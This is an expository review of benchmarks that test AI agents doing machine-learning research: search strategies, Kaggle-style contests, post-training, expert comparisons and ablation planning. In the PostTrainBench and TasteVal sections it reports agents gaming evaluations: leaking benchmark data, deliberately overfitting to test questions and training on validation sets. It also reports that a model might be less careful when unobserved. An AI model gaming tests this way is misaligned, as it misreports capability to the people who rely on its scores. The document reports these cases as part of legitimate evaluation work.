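Autoresearch is a greedy hill-climber that always builds on its best version so far. Other agents keep several versions and can branch from any of them. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this more elaborate search gives better results. It ran six agents on 18 machine-learning research tasks, three times each, with 100 experiments per run. All six used the same language model, GPT-5.4, and the same code editor, so only the search strategy differed. The agents saw validation scores during the run, and the benchmark scored the best version on a hidden test set afterwards.

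The benchmark measures improvement as a share of the metric's full range:

improvement = max(0, (agent's score − baseline score) / |best possible score − worst possible score|)

An agent that raises accuracy from 70% to 80% scores 0.10, and one that makes a model worse scores 0. The AI Scientist v2, which runs a four-stage tree search and keeps a journal of its findings, averaged 0.193, and Autoresearch averaged 0.192. AIDE, another tree-search agent, averaged 0.178, and OpenEvolve, which maintains a population of programs, averaged 0.151. The remaining two agents averaged 0.132 each.

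The top two agents' lead, which Zou and colleagues describe as large, depends on a few tasks. On a privacy-auditing task, three agents scored between 0.48 and 0.58 and the other three scored almost zero. On a continual-learning task, the top two scored about 0.35 and 0.38, though their results varied greatly between repeats, and no other agent exceeded 0.17. Without these two tasks, the six agents' averages would range only from 0.143 to 0.165, and autoresearch would come fourth. The finding that elaborate search gave little or no advantage over keep-or-revert within 100 experiments is better supported.

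The averages may obscure differences between kinds of task. In a later comparison of seven agents, autoresearch ranked first on tasks where many small edits improved the score and sixth on tasks where few did. This pattern makes sense because a greedy search discards any edit that doesn't help immediately, even if it would have led to a better result later. Zou and colleagues therefore built a seventh agent that starts greedily and branches out once progress stalls. It averaged 0.208, but they tested it on the same 18 tasks that they had drawn the idea from, so this result needs confirmation on other tasks.

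Some support comes from an agent that arrived at a similar rule by itself. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let a research agent rewrite its own code for eight days. The starting version was greedy. The final version alternated between five styles of solution, and every five steps it also developed its best solution in a different style. It scored higher than the starting version on FML-bench, which was not used to select the rewrites. However, its prompts on that benchmark were also about one-fiftieth as long, and Srikanth and colleagues could not determine which changes were responsible for the higher score.

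Both studies compared agents with one another and did not include a sweep algorithm. The agents could change the code as well as the settings.

### Changes outside a fixed search space

An agent that edits code can make changes that no one listed in advance, which a sweep algorithm cannot do. This is the main argument for using an agent even if it is no better at tuning. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, recorded what such agents did over 1,197 trials. Each agent specialized in one area, such as architecture, data or the optimizer, and all of them could read a shared record of earlier trials. People did not intervene after setting up the system.

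| Task | Start | Best result | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model under a 16 MB size limit (bits per byte) | 1.0810 | 1.0722 | 0.81% lower |
| Language-model training in a fixed time (CORE, a combined test score) | 0.1618 | 0.2244 | 38.7% higher |
| Image classifier trained to 96% accuracy (seconds) | 26.36 | 25.15 | 4.59% faster |

Only 45 of the 1,197 trials produced an improvement that the system kept. Another 592 ran properly but produced no improvement, and the remaining 560 crashed or broke a limit on size, time or accuracy.

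The largest single gain, 0.033 of the total 0.063, came from the first increase in training data, which an earlier change made possible. An agent had noticed that the model's mixture of short and long attention windows forced some layers to use slow code. It switched every layer to long windows, which allowed all 12 to use a faster routine. Later agents read about this in the shared record and used the time saved to train on more data.

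A sweep might also have found some of this improvement. The window pattern was one of the 14 settings in Ferreira and colleagues' search space, and a sweep could also vary the amount of training data. The target ratio of data to model size rose from 12 to 130. A faster routine alone is unlikely to explain an elevenfold increase, so the original recipe probably left much of its time limit unused, and much of the 38.7% may come from longer training. Some of the image classifier's speed-up was similarly mundane, since the agents removed accuracy checks used only for logging.

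Other edits would not fit in an ordinary search space. For the size-limited language model, agents added a gate to each attention head that adjusts the head's output based on the input, and a loss term that applies only while the model adapts to the evaluation text. The first trial of the loss term improved the score but exceeded the size limit by 2,056 bytes. A sweep algorithm would have received only a failed result, but an agent kept the idea in a later trial and saved the space elsewhere.

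Ning and colleagues counted 157 trials, or 13.1%, in the architecture category. They treat this as a lower bound on structural changes, because specialists in other areas also rewrote code. But some architecture trials might only have changed a number, such as the width of a layer, so the true share of structural changes could be higher or lower. The agents mostly combined known techniques, and none proposed a fundamentally new kind of model.

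In a 200-trial test on the size-limited task, agents with the shared record found 16 improvements and agents without it found 3. Without the record, 61.5% of trials exceeded the evaluation time limit, against 19.0% with it. This resembles the memory failures in autoresearch, in which an agent that does not know where earlier trials failed keeps wasting trials in the same place. However, each condition had only one run. None used a sweep algorithm, so the study does not show how far TPE would have got from the same starting points.

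*Automating ML for Science* (October 2026) first let Claude Opus 4.6 improve models for scientific problems by editing code freely. It then gave the agent the same 12 hours and eight processors but let it run only random search and TPE over the existing hyperparameters. On some tasks, tuning alone achieved little of the gain from free editing. In one case, the unrestricted agent had used knowledge of the scientific field to rewrite the loss function. Ten of the 20 starting models were already tuned, which left less room for a sweep to improve them.

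In autoresearch, by contrast, free editing gave Opus 4.6 no clear advantage over the 14 settings, and Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 did worse with it. This is most likely because the 14 settings already included the main choices about the model's structure, which left less for code editing to add. Whether an agent beats a sweep may depend as much on the quality of the search space as on the agent.

Agents that are free to change how a model learns often only tune the existing method. In *AI4AI-Bench*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) asked six systems, including ones based on GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models, to improve the training algorithms in ten research projects. Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, 141 left the learning procedure alone and adjusted things like hyperparameters, model capacity or training length. On a scale where the original algorithm scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores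 1, the submissions that changed the learning procedure averaged 0.226, and the rest averaged 0.126.

This gap does not prove that changing the learning procedure caused the better results, because stronger systems may be both more willing to try it and better at everything else. Higher reasoning effort raised the share of submissions that changed the learning procedure from 8% to 64%, and the average score from 0.094 to 0.196. At low effort, an agent with full access to the code mostly did what a sweep algorithm could have done, and on average it scored slightly worse than the code it started with.

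## Benchmarks that set agents against human experts

Several benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a common scoring method) compare agents with skilled people who plan experiments. MLE-bench places agents on the leaderboards of past data-science contests, and PostTrainBench compares models that agents train with models that professional teams released. In RE-Bench and TasteVal, experts attempted the same tasks as the agents, under limits on time or computing power.

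Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, describe RE-Bench as seven research-engineering problems with automatic scoring and time limits. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, point out that RE-Bench and MLE-bench both mix the ability to choose good experiments with the ability to write working code quickly. The difference matters for sweeps because the training code often exists already and the agent mainly has to decide what to run.

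### Kaggle contests

Kaggle hosts machine-learning contests in which entrants receive a dataset and a metric and compete to make the best predictions on hidden test data. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury et al., 2024) turned 75 finished contests into tasks for agents. The researchers kept each contest's metric, wrote new grading code and saved a copy of the leaderboard. Kaggle often keeps the original test data private. In those cases, the researchers made a new test set, usually from 10% of the public training data.

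MLE-bench gives an agent 24 hours per contest and no starting code. The agent can check that its file of predictions has a valid format, but it never sees a score, so it has to set aside its own validation data to choose between its models. This makes MLE-bench a harder test of unsupervised model selection than benchmarks that report a validation score to the agent.

The main result is the share of attempts that would have won a medal. Medal thresholds depend on the number of teams in a contest. With 2,000 teams, the top 200 (10%) earn at least bronze, the top 100 at least silver and the top 14 gold. With 80 teams, the top 32 (40%) earn at least bronze.

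In 2024 the best combination, OpenAI's o1-preview running in AIDE, won medals in 16.9% of attempts. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of attempts in AIDE, but only 4.4% and 0.8% in two general-purpose agent frameworks. AIDE kept prompting the model to improve its solution until time ran out, while agents in the other two frameworks sometimes quit within minutes.

Raising the time limit to 100 hours increased GPT-4o's medal rate only modestly, to 11.8%. The number of medals sometimes fell during these longer runs because AIDE did not always pick its best attempt. Adding a second graphics processor made no clear difference, and the researchers found no attempt to use it in the several logs they read from those runs.

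Repeated attempts appeared to help much more. With eight attempts per contest, o1-preview's medal rate doubled to 34.1%. But a contest counted as a success if any attempt earned a medal, and only someone with the test scores can know which one did. An unattended agent would have to choose an attempt by validation score, and would sometimes choose wrongly.

Agents have improved a great deal since then. In February 2026, *MARS* reported medals in 62.7% of attempts and gold in 33.8%, using a version that ran two parallel searches on two H100 processors. The original tests used one much weaker processor, so better hardware may explain part of the increase. These results also predate most current models.

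A medal does not necessarily mean that the agent would have beaten the human contestants in a fair contest. The contestants often had weeks or months, but they worked with older methods, and many winning solutions have since become public. A model may have learned some of them in training. To test for this, Chan and colleagues rewrote the contest descriptions to make them harder to recognise. GPT-4o's medal rate was 8.4% with the new descriptions and 8.5% with the originals, which suggests that it was not simply recalling solutions. This result may not hold for later models.

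The medal rate does not show how much of this work is tuning and model selection rather than preparing data or fixing bugs. Chan and colleagues found that agents did well where well-known approaches were enough and struggled to recover from mistakes. *Automating ML for Science* similarly reports that, across 25 scientific tasks, four agents mostly used the same general engineering techniques and rarely made changes specific to the problem. Choosing and adjusting standard methods is probably a large part of what earns medals too, but the share is unknown.

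Other benchmarks give the agent a working program to start from. According to *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), MLGym has 13 tasks, ranging from image classification to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each comes with a baseline and its own scoring code, and one of the two reported measures is whether the agent beats the baseline. An agent might beat it with better hyperparameters alone, so success on MLGym does not show that the agent can match an expert.

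*AgentHPOBench* (2026) is closer to a pure hyperparameter sweep. In each of its 30 tasks, the agent works with code from a research project, reads the metrics and logs after each run, and chooses the next hyperparameters. Agents improved on the starting baselines but often stayed below the reported reference performance. Results also varied with the subject, the computing budget and the software around the model. Tuning unfamiliar research code therefore seems harder for agents than one might expect from the best MLE-bench scores.

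### Post-training small language models

Post-training turns a language model that only continues text into one that answers questions and follows instructions. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on this task by pairing each of four small base models with each of seven target benchmarks, for 28 combinations. The targets include school mathematics, Python programming and function calling, in which a model must produce a correct command for a software tool. For each combination, the agent has ten hours on one H100 processor. It gets an evaluation script but must find the training data, write the training code and choose every hyperparameter itself.

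| Models | Weighted average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Base models without training | 7.5 |
| Base models with worked examples in the prompt | 18.1 |
| Trained by Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | 23.2 |
| Trained by Claude Opus 4.8, version 1.1 of the benchmark | 33.8 |
| Trained by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, separate test | 36.4 |
| Official releases from the models' developers | 51.1 |

The conference version of *PostTrainBench* gives 27.9% for the best agent. The two newer scores in the table come from *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Gao, Yu and colleagues took the Opus 4.8 score from the official results and tested DeepSeek's model themselves. The DeepSeek score is not directly comparable with the official ones because their test used a less powerful processor but gave the agent extra instructions and pre-downloaded datasets.

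Agents have closed much of the gap to the professional teams, but the first part was probably the easiest to close. Rank and colleagues expected that agents could reach about 30% just by teaching the base models to follow instructions and format their answers properly. The second row of the table supports this, since a few worked examples in the prompt more than doubled the score without any training. The researchers argued that going much further would probably take reinforcement learning, training on a stronger model's answers, or new methods. DeepSeek's model used a stronger model's answers as training data in 10 of its 28 runs.

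Agents have already beaten the official models on narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, against 67% for Google's own version, but the agent had only one benchmark to optimise while Google was building a general assistant. The score also warrants caution because the function-calling dataset's section labelled "train" contains the evaluation questions, and the same agent trained on it in runs with three of the four base models. Any run the benchmark's judge flags gets the base model's score, so the 89% presumably comes from a run that passed, but the judge is a language model and can miss violations.

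The agents spent most of their effort on data and tuning. All of them relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Only Claude models added reinforcement learning, and only in some runs. Rank and colleagues found that agents wrote up to ten successive versions of the training script in a single task, changing data preparation, formatting and hyperparameters. They concluded that agents treated the choice of method as largely settled.

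In one published run, Claude Opus 4.5 had ten hours to train Gemma-3-4B to write Python without help. It started with 203,178 examples and two passes through the data, which would have taken nearly 15 hours. This first training run hit a time limit after 5 hours and 43 minutes, at 38% complete. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples, fixed a missing file and reached 28.7% accuracy. A last run with 30,000 examples reached 37.3%. A short timing test at the start would have saved more than half the budget. The agent also checked its models on 150 problems from the target benchmark as it worked, so the reported accuracy is partly based on results that had already guided its decisions.

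More trials did not mean better results. Gao and colleagues counted the completed training runs and how many of them brought an improvement.

| Agent's model | Training runs | Runs that brought an improvement | Final score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 586 | 19% | 26.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 522 | 21% | 27.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 140 | 41% | 29.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 202 | 49% | 36.4 |

GPT-5.4 tended to run many small experiments, often on a few hundred examples, and rarely trained all of a model's weights. It also often left the setting for the end-of-sequence token unchanged. A model produces this token to end its output, and a model that has not learned to produce it keeps writing after the answer is complete.

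The only symptom of the stopping problem is a poor score, which the agent may wrongly attribute to its data or learning rate. Gao and colleagues examined 100 runs from frontier models and found the problem in 23. In another 100 runs, people gave the agents instructions that warned about this and other common mistakes, and the number fell to 14. The same instructions worked much better against training on too little data, which fell from 22 runs to 3, possibly because that mistake is easy to see in the configuration.

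Agents also broke the rules. A language model auditing the runs flagged data leakage 23 times across five agents. Opus 4.6, which had the best overall score, received 12 of the flags in 84 runs. In one case it had renamed functions copied from the benchmark but kept their logic and test cases. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of a science benchmark, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that the purpose was to overfit. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no flags.

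### TasteVal's separation of planning from coding

TasteVal measures how well a model plans experiments and learns from the results. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes each experiment in words and cannot write or run experiment code. A second agent, the Coder, implements the experiment, runs it on one H100 and writes a report. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, whether the Researcher is a model or a person, and it is not told which.

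If a plan leaves out something essential, the Coder may not fill the gap. It marks the experiment as failed and explains what is missing. Its reports give results without conclusions or suggestions. A separate language model rejects vague or overly detailed plans, and another blocks reports that contain test scores or advice. The Researcher sees validation scores throughout, and the test score of the submission it finally chooses decides the result.

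The eight tasks cover problems such as selecting pre-training data, fine-tuning models and defending models against adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret so that no model can train on them, but they published one unused task as an example. In it, the Researcher selects 500 million tokens from about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages to train a small language model with a fixed script. The Researcher can also change ten training settings, including the learning rate, batch size and weight decay. An ordinary sweep would cover those settings but not the choice of documents.

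The researchers recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field before starting. Experts and models had the same limits of 40 hours of processor use and 120 hours overall, and the experts could not use AI to plan or interpret experiments. The human baseline is the best expert attempt on each task, while each model's score is the average of its six attempts, which gives the experts a slight advantage.

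### The compute multiplier

The main measure is how much computing the expert and the model need to reach the same score. Two runs rarely end at the same score, so the comparison uses the lower of the two final scores, s:

compute multiplier = expert's processor hours to reach s / model's processor hours to reach s

The run with the lower final score counts as having used its whole budget. Suppose the expert ends at 1.0 after 40 hours, and the model first reaches 1.0 after 20 hours and ends at 1.5. The multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model instead ended at 0.6, and the expert had passed 0.6 after 10 hours, the multiplier would be 10/40 = 0.25. A model's overall figure is the geometric mean of its multipliers, which for these two results is √(2 × 0.25), or about 0.71.

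Direct comparison does not work when one side is far better than the other. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare each model with whichever of three references is closest to it in release date: GPT-4, the experts (whom they date to the release of Opus 4.8) or Claude Opus 5.0. They then convert the results into human units, using models that can be measured against two references. The figures for the newest models were converted this way.

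A second measure, the performance multiplier, does not account for computing time. It puts a deliberately weak solution at 0 and the best expert's final score at 1.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Performance multiplier (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
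| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 (0.91–1.35) |
| Best expert per task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 (0.06–0.48) |

Opus 5.5 needed less than half the experts' computing time, and the interval for its multiplier lies wholly above 1. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can differ between them by orders of magnitude. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 each refused one task, but scoring everyone on the remaining seven barely changed their results. An average run by Opus 5.5 cost $282, including the Coder and processor time, against $9,123 for an expert, mostly in salary. At about a thirtieth of the cost, a team could afford many more attempts, although each would also need 40 hours of processor time.

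The compute multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since then (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). Their performance multiplier doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant acceleration. The two rates probably differ because scores rise slowly late in a run. If an expert spends the last 20 hours on a gain of a few percent, a model whose final result is only slightly better can pass the expert's final score at the halfway point, which gives it a compute multiplier of 2. The figure of 1.14 is more relevant to someone who cares more about the quality of the final model than about the cost of compute.

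The division of labour could have limited the models' performance, since the Researcher cannot see the code. To check, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do both jobs. Its compute multiplier was 0.80, against 0.84 with a separate Coder, a difference well within the noise. Working alone, it made about three times as many training runs but scored its work half as often, and it was slightly more likely to act on noise in the validation score.

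### Tuning, noise and rule-breaking in TasteVal

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 final submissions by originality. "Tuned" submissions follow an existing recipe, perhaps with a hyperparameter sweep. "Composed" ones combine published techniques without changing them, and "modified" ones alter at least one technique. Among the experts' submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. Tuned submissions were the majority among model runs with a compute multiplier below 0.5, and composed ones were the majority above it. The classifier found no genuinely new component in any submission, from a model or a person.

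Jaffe and Sherburn observed that weaker, older models such as o1 typically ran hyperparameter sweeps over their first valid solution and improved little after that. The better runs seem to have used more of their budget to find a good approach, although the classification alone can't show that this caused their higher scores.

The experts remained better at judging whether a difference was real. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts with the strongest results measured the spread between repeated runs in their first experiment, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that spread. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed, so it could easily mistake seed noise for an improvement. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, whereas people usually made one change at a time.

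More deliberate planning may help agents use compute more efficiently. In one test, Opus 5.0 had to generate 200,000 tokens of reasoning and other output before it could wait idle during an experiment. It began to write down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping a run before seeing the results. Its compute efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, but the interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes 1, which would mean no change, and the total cost rose by 53%.

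Such predictions could also help expose silent bugs, but models' forecasts are only moderately accurate so far. Jaffe and Sherburn asked several models to predict the validation scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the earlier results. Guessing that each score would equal the previous one gave an average scaled error of 0.608. Even perfect predictions would have an error of at least 0.211 because of random variation in training and scoring. The best models closed about half of the gap between these two errors.

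After each run, an auditor based on Opus 5.5 searched the transcripts and logs for submissions that broke the task's rules. The researchers confirmed each flagged case by hand and threw those submissions out. The run's result then came from the remaining submission with the best validation score. Training on the validation set was the most common violation, at 33% of the invalid submissions. The final submission was invalid in 10% of runs by Kimi K2.5 and 8% of runs by GPT-5.4, but in none by Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.0 at its highest effort setting.

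That is a much better record than on PostTrainBench, but the conditions were stricter. The Researcher could not touch the scoring code or the test data, and Jaffe and Sherburn had written the prompts and tasks to discourage cheating. People checked only the cases the auditor flagged, so the count excludes any violations it missed. In about half of the 16 runs the researchers examined, Fable 5.1 mentioned a grader or verifier and then chose the stricter reading of the rules. The model might be less careful in a sweep where it expects no one to check.

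### Decisions that the agents did not have to make

In all of these benchmarks, people had made some of the most error-prone decisions before the agent started.

| Benchmark | What people had already settled | What remained for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Seven problems, time limits, automatic scoring | Solving each problem |
| MLE-bench | Metric, test set, grading code | Validation split, code, model choice, tuning |
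| MLGym | Metric, scoring code, working baseline | Improvements to the baseline |
| AgentHPOBench | Research code and reference results | Hyperparameters for each run |
| PostTrainBench | Base model, target benchmark, evaluation script | Training data, code, method, hyperparameters |
| TasteVal | Metric, three-way data split, scoring code, coding agent | Which experiments to run and which result to submit |

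PostTrainBench gives agents the most freedom, and agents are furthest behind the professionals there, though the professionals had far more computing power. TasteVal gives agents much less freedom. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that can be scored quickly and with little noise, and they acknowledge that this may overstate how well models would do in frontier research.

For four tasks, they also withheld the metric, the validation set and all scores, and told the Researcher only that a hidden score existed. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had been able to see the metric, so these figures probably understate how the models would compare with people who could not.

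With no scores to guide them, the two models nearly always put together test data of their own. For this, Opus 5.0 frequently chose public datasets that resembled its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly held out part of its own training data, and its scores on that part often predicted its test scores poorly.

A high score on these benchmarks is good evidence that an agent can find a strong configuration once people have supplied a question and a reliable measure of success. It is weaker evidence about research in which the question is open. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested completed all the engineering for two such projects, but the original researchers rejected both papers.

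The benchmarks also don't test whether an agent understands why its solution works. MLE-bench grades a file of predictions, and PostTrainBench and TasteVal grade a final submission. None of them deducts points for a false belief about what each component contributed. If a bug damages only the film-review runs that use augmentation, the agent might drop augmentation, tune everything else and submit a classifier that beats the expert's. It would get a high score even though its ablation gave the wrong answer about augmentation.

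## Tests of ablation planning and execution

An ablation is harder to evaluate than a sweep, which produces a configuration that can be scored on a test set. An ablation produces a claim, such as "augmentation adds 0.6 points", and no single score shows whether the claim is true or was worth testing. An ablation that finds no effect may be as well done as one that finds a large effect. The agent also has more to decide than in a sweep, because it must choose a claim to test, decide what to hold fixed while one part changes, and interpret the numbers.

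Researchers have tested agents indirectly. They compare an agent's plan with ablations that people proposed, ask experts to rate the plan, or score a program after the agent has used ablations to improve it.

### Two parts that interact

Suppose a baseline scores 70, and a new method adds two parts to it, A and B.

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 70 | 71 |
| With A | 72 | 78 |

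The usual ablation starts from the full method and removes one part at a time. If parts A and B together raise a baseline's score from 70 to 78, and removing A lowers the score to 71 while removing B lowers it to 72, the losses are 7 and 6. They add up to 13, although the full method gains only 8 over the baseline. Adding each part to the baseline separately gives gains of 2 for A and 1 for B, or 3 in total. Both sets of numbers are correct, because each part adds more when the other is present. A, for example, adds 7 points with B and 2 without it.

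A full two-by-two design runs all four combinations, so it can measure the interaction:

78 − 72 − 71 + 70 = 5

These 5 points appear only when both parts are present. Summing the losses from removing each part counts them twice (8 + 5 = 13), and summing the gains from adding each part alone leaves them out (8 − 5 = 3).

Many papers add parts one after another, which hides the interaction in a different way. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a set of benchmarks for research agents, includes a task with a draft table of this kind. The scores are 61.2 for the baseline, 66.2 with module A, 67.2 with A and B, and 67.7 with all three modules. The agent has to check the table against the configurations and logs and write a paragraph about it. The expected conclusion is that module A provides the largest gain. But the table covers only four of the eight possible combinations, and the credit each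 module gets can depend on the order in which they are added. In the two-part example, adding A first gives A 2 points and B 6, while adding B first gives B 1 point and A 7.

Testing every combination of parts soon requires many runs. A method with five parts has 32 combinations, while testing the full method and then removing one part at a time takes only 6 runs. Estimating an interaction also combines four noisy scores, instead of the two in a simple comparison, so each combination needs twice as many seeds to reach the same precision.

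If an agent doesn't retune after removing a part, its ablation can show an interaction that does not exist. Suppose A alone and B alone would each score 74 with well-chosen settings, so that each part adds 4 points whether or not the other is present. The agent reuses the full method's learning rate, which lowers the score of the version with only A by 2 points and the version with only B by 3. The results then match the table above exactly, so the agent cannot detect the mistake from the four scores. It would report a loss of 7 points from removing A and 6 from removing B, instead of 4 each, and an interaction of 5 points instead of none.

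### Comparing plans with published ablations

*AblationBench* tests planning without running any experiments. In its first task, a language model reads a published paper up to the end of the method section and proposes up to five ablations. The benchmark compares these with the ablations the authors reported, which total 230 across 83 papers. The second task uses 350 complete submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The model proposes two missing ablations for each, and the benchmark compares them with those the official reviewers asked for.

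In the first task, two ablations match if they change the same component in a compatible way. If the original ablation replaced a component, the proposal must include at least one of the same replacements. Suppose the original ablation of the film-review classifier replaced synonym swaps with random deletions. A proposal to try random deletions or shuffled words would match, but a proposal to remove augmentation altogether would not. The second task has looser rules because reviews are often vague. The component must still match, but the exact change matters only if the reviewer specified one. Three language models vote on each match. Their agreement with human labels is moderate, with a kappa of 0.62 (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect).

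GPT-5.4 did best in the 2026 version of the benchmark. It found 52% of the authors' ablations and 37% of the reviewers' suggestions, or 45% on average. This share is called recall. Precision is the share of the model's proposals that match, and it was 33%. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The benchmark also compared a single prompt with an agent that could open the paper's files, run commands and revise its plan before submitting it.

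| Model | F1, single prompt | F1, agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.26 | 0.23 |

Plain prompting beat the agent for three of the five models and tied with it for the other two, including the best model. The agent's tools probably helped little because the single prompt already contained the whole text and there were no experiments to run. The extra steps likely served mainly to give weaker models more chances to make mistakes. Agents that took more steps did not score better. The result is weak evidence about agents that can run a quick experiment before deciding which ablations matter.

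Ten doctoral students in machine learning each planned ablations for one unfamiliar paper and reached an F1 of 0.66, against 0.43 for GPT-5.4. The true gap is probably smaller, because the researchers excluded five other students whose answers showed that they had not understood the task or the paper, but did not screen the model's plans in the same way. The students also had 1.82 times the model's precision, partly because they could stop early, while models tend to propose a fixed number of ablations. Half of the test papers list three or fewer ablations, so a model that always proposes five cannot exceed 60% precision on them if no two proposals match the same ablation.

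Models were much better at finding removals than modifications, although modifications made up 59% of the authors' ablations. A modification requires a sensible substitute for the component, but models often suggested different hyperparameter values instead, which turns the ablation into a small sweep.

### Whether the authors' list is a fair standard

One of the benchmark's papers proposes two techniques for predicting numbers when some values are rare. One smooths the labels and the other smooths the model's internal features. Qwen 3.5 suggested a two-by-two design comparing each technique alone with both together. The suggestion earned no credit because it was not on the authors' list of ablations, which covered details such as the shape of the smoothing curve. The authors may well have run this comparison under another name, since annotators recorded only experiments that a paper explicitly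 called ablations.

Valuable proposals that are missing from the authors' list seem to be fairly rare. On the papers set aside for development, 58 of GPT-5.4's 105 proposals matched the list, and the researchers judged another 7 to be valuable. Counting those 7 would raise the share of good proposals from 55% to 62%. The reviewers' suggestions also look reasonable, since authors accepted them for 41 of 50 papers, though authors have an incentive to agree with their reviewers.

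A more serious problem is that authors choose ablations partly to support their method. They can easily leave out an experiment that might show a component to be useless, and a planner that suggests that experiment then gets no credit in the authors' task. The reviewers' task partly corrects for this. *Act As a Real Researcher* tests an agent on this problem directly by giving it 150 experiment logs and asking which ablation configurations are missing and whether the gaps amount to cherry-picking. According to the paper, agents often accept reported results at face value.

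*AbGen* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models design ablations, using 1,500 examples from 807 papers on language processing. The model receives a summary of the research and the name of one component, and designs an ablation for that component. An expert rates the design from 1 to 5 before seeing the paper's own version, and may adjust the ratings afterwards.

| Source of the design | Importance | Faithfulness | Soundness | Average |
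|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 4.65 | 4.93 | 4.83 | 4.80 |
| The papers' authors | 4.70 | 4.90 | 4.70 | 4.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, the best model | 4.23 | 4.00 | 4.11 | 4.11 |

Two experts designed ablations for 20 examples without seeing the authors' versions, and their designs scored about as well as the authors' did. This suggests that more than one design can be good. It does not show that the authors picked the right components to ablate, because the benchmark supplies the component.

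The model fell furthest short on faithfulness, which measures whether the design fits the setup of the main experiment. It therefore had more trouble choosing what to hold fixed than explaining why the ablation mattered. Common errors included contradicting the paper's baseline, removing only part of the component, and leaving out a comparison group.

Brief expert feedback may be enough to fix many of these errors. The researchers took 20 poor designs from GPT-4o, and experts wrote at most 50 words of feedback on each. After revision, the average faithfulness rating rose from 2.1 to 4.2 and soundness from 2.0 to 4.6. Some of this improvement might have happened anyway, since the researchers had picked unusually bad designs and did not test a second attempt without feedback.

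Expert rating is slow and hard to automate. When used as a judge, GPT-4.1-mini gave all 18 models almost the same overall scores, between 4.65 and 4.96, while the experts' averages ranged from 3.28 to 4.11. The models in this study date from mid-2025 and worked from a single prompt, so current agents may do better.

List-matching takes few resources and is reasonably good at showing whether a model can identify a method's main components. It is less suitable for judging an agent meant to check a claim independently, because the most useful ablation may be one the authors avoided.

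### Running the ablations

An agent can plan an ablation well and still fail to implement it. *AblateCell* (2026) describes an agent that takes published code for virtual cells (models of how cells behave), reproduces the original results and then runs ablations. The agent succeeded on 88.9% of tasks across three code repositories, with an average cost of $6.30 and an average time of 45 minutes.

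The researchers also ablated the agent itself. Merging its separate planning and execution stages cut its success rate to 65.4%. The agent normally keeps each ablation in its own copy of the code so that several can run in parallel. Without the copies, success stayed at 88.9% but the average time rose to 78.5 minutes. The sample of three repositories is small, but the results suggest that agents can carry out routine ablations with few resources when working code and published results already exist. The agent can also check its setup against the published results, which would not exist for a new method.

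### MLE-STAR's use of ablations to guide a search

Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *MLE-STAR*, put ablations to a different use. Their agent enters Kaggle contests and uses ablations to decide which part of its own program to improve:

1. Search the web for four suitable models and combine the best ones into a first program.
2. Write and run a script that disables or changes two or three parts of the program, one at a time.
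3. Summarise the output and pick the block of code whose change affected the score most, with a preference for blocks not yet improved.
4. Try four ways of improving that block and keep the best if it raises the validation score.
5. Return to step 2. After four rounds, combine two programs developed in parallel.

On the 22 easier contests of MLE-bench, MLE-STAR won medals in 43.9% of attempts with Gemini 2.0 Flash. AIDE, which has no ablation step, won medals in 25.8% with the same model. MLE-STAR reached 37.9% without combining programs at the end. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, the full system reached 63.6%.

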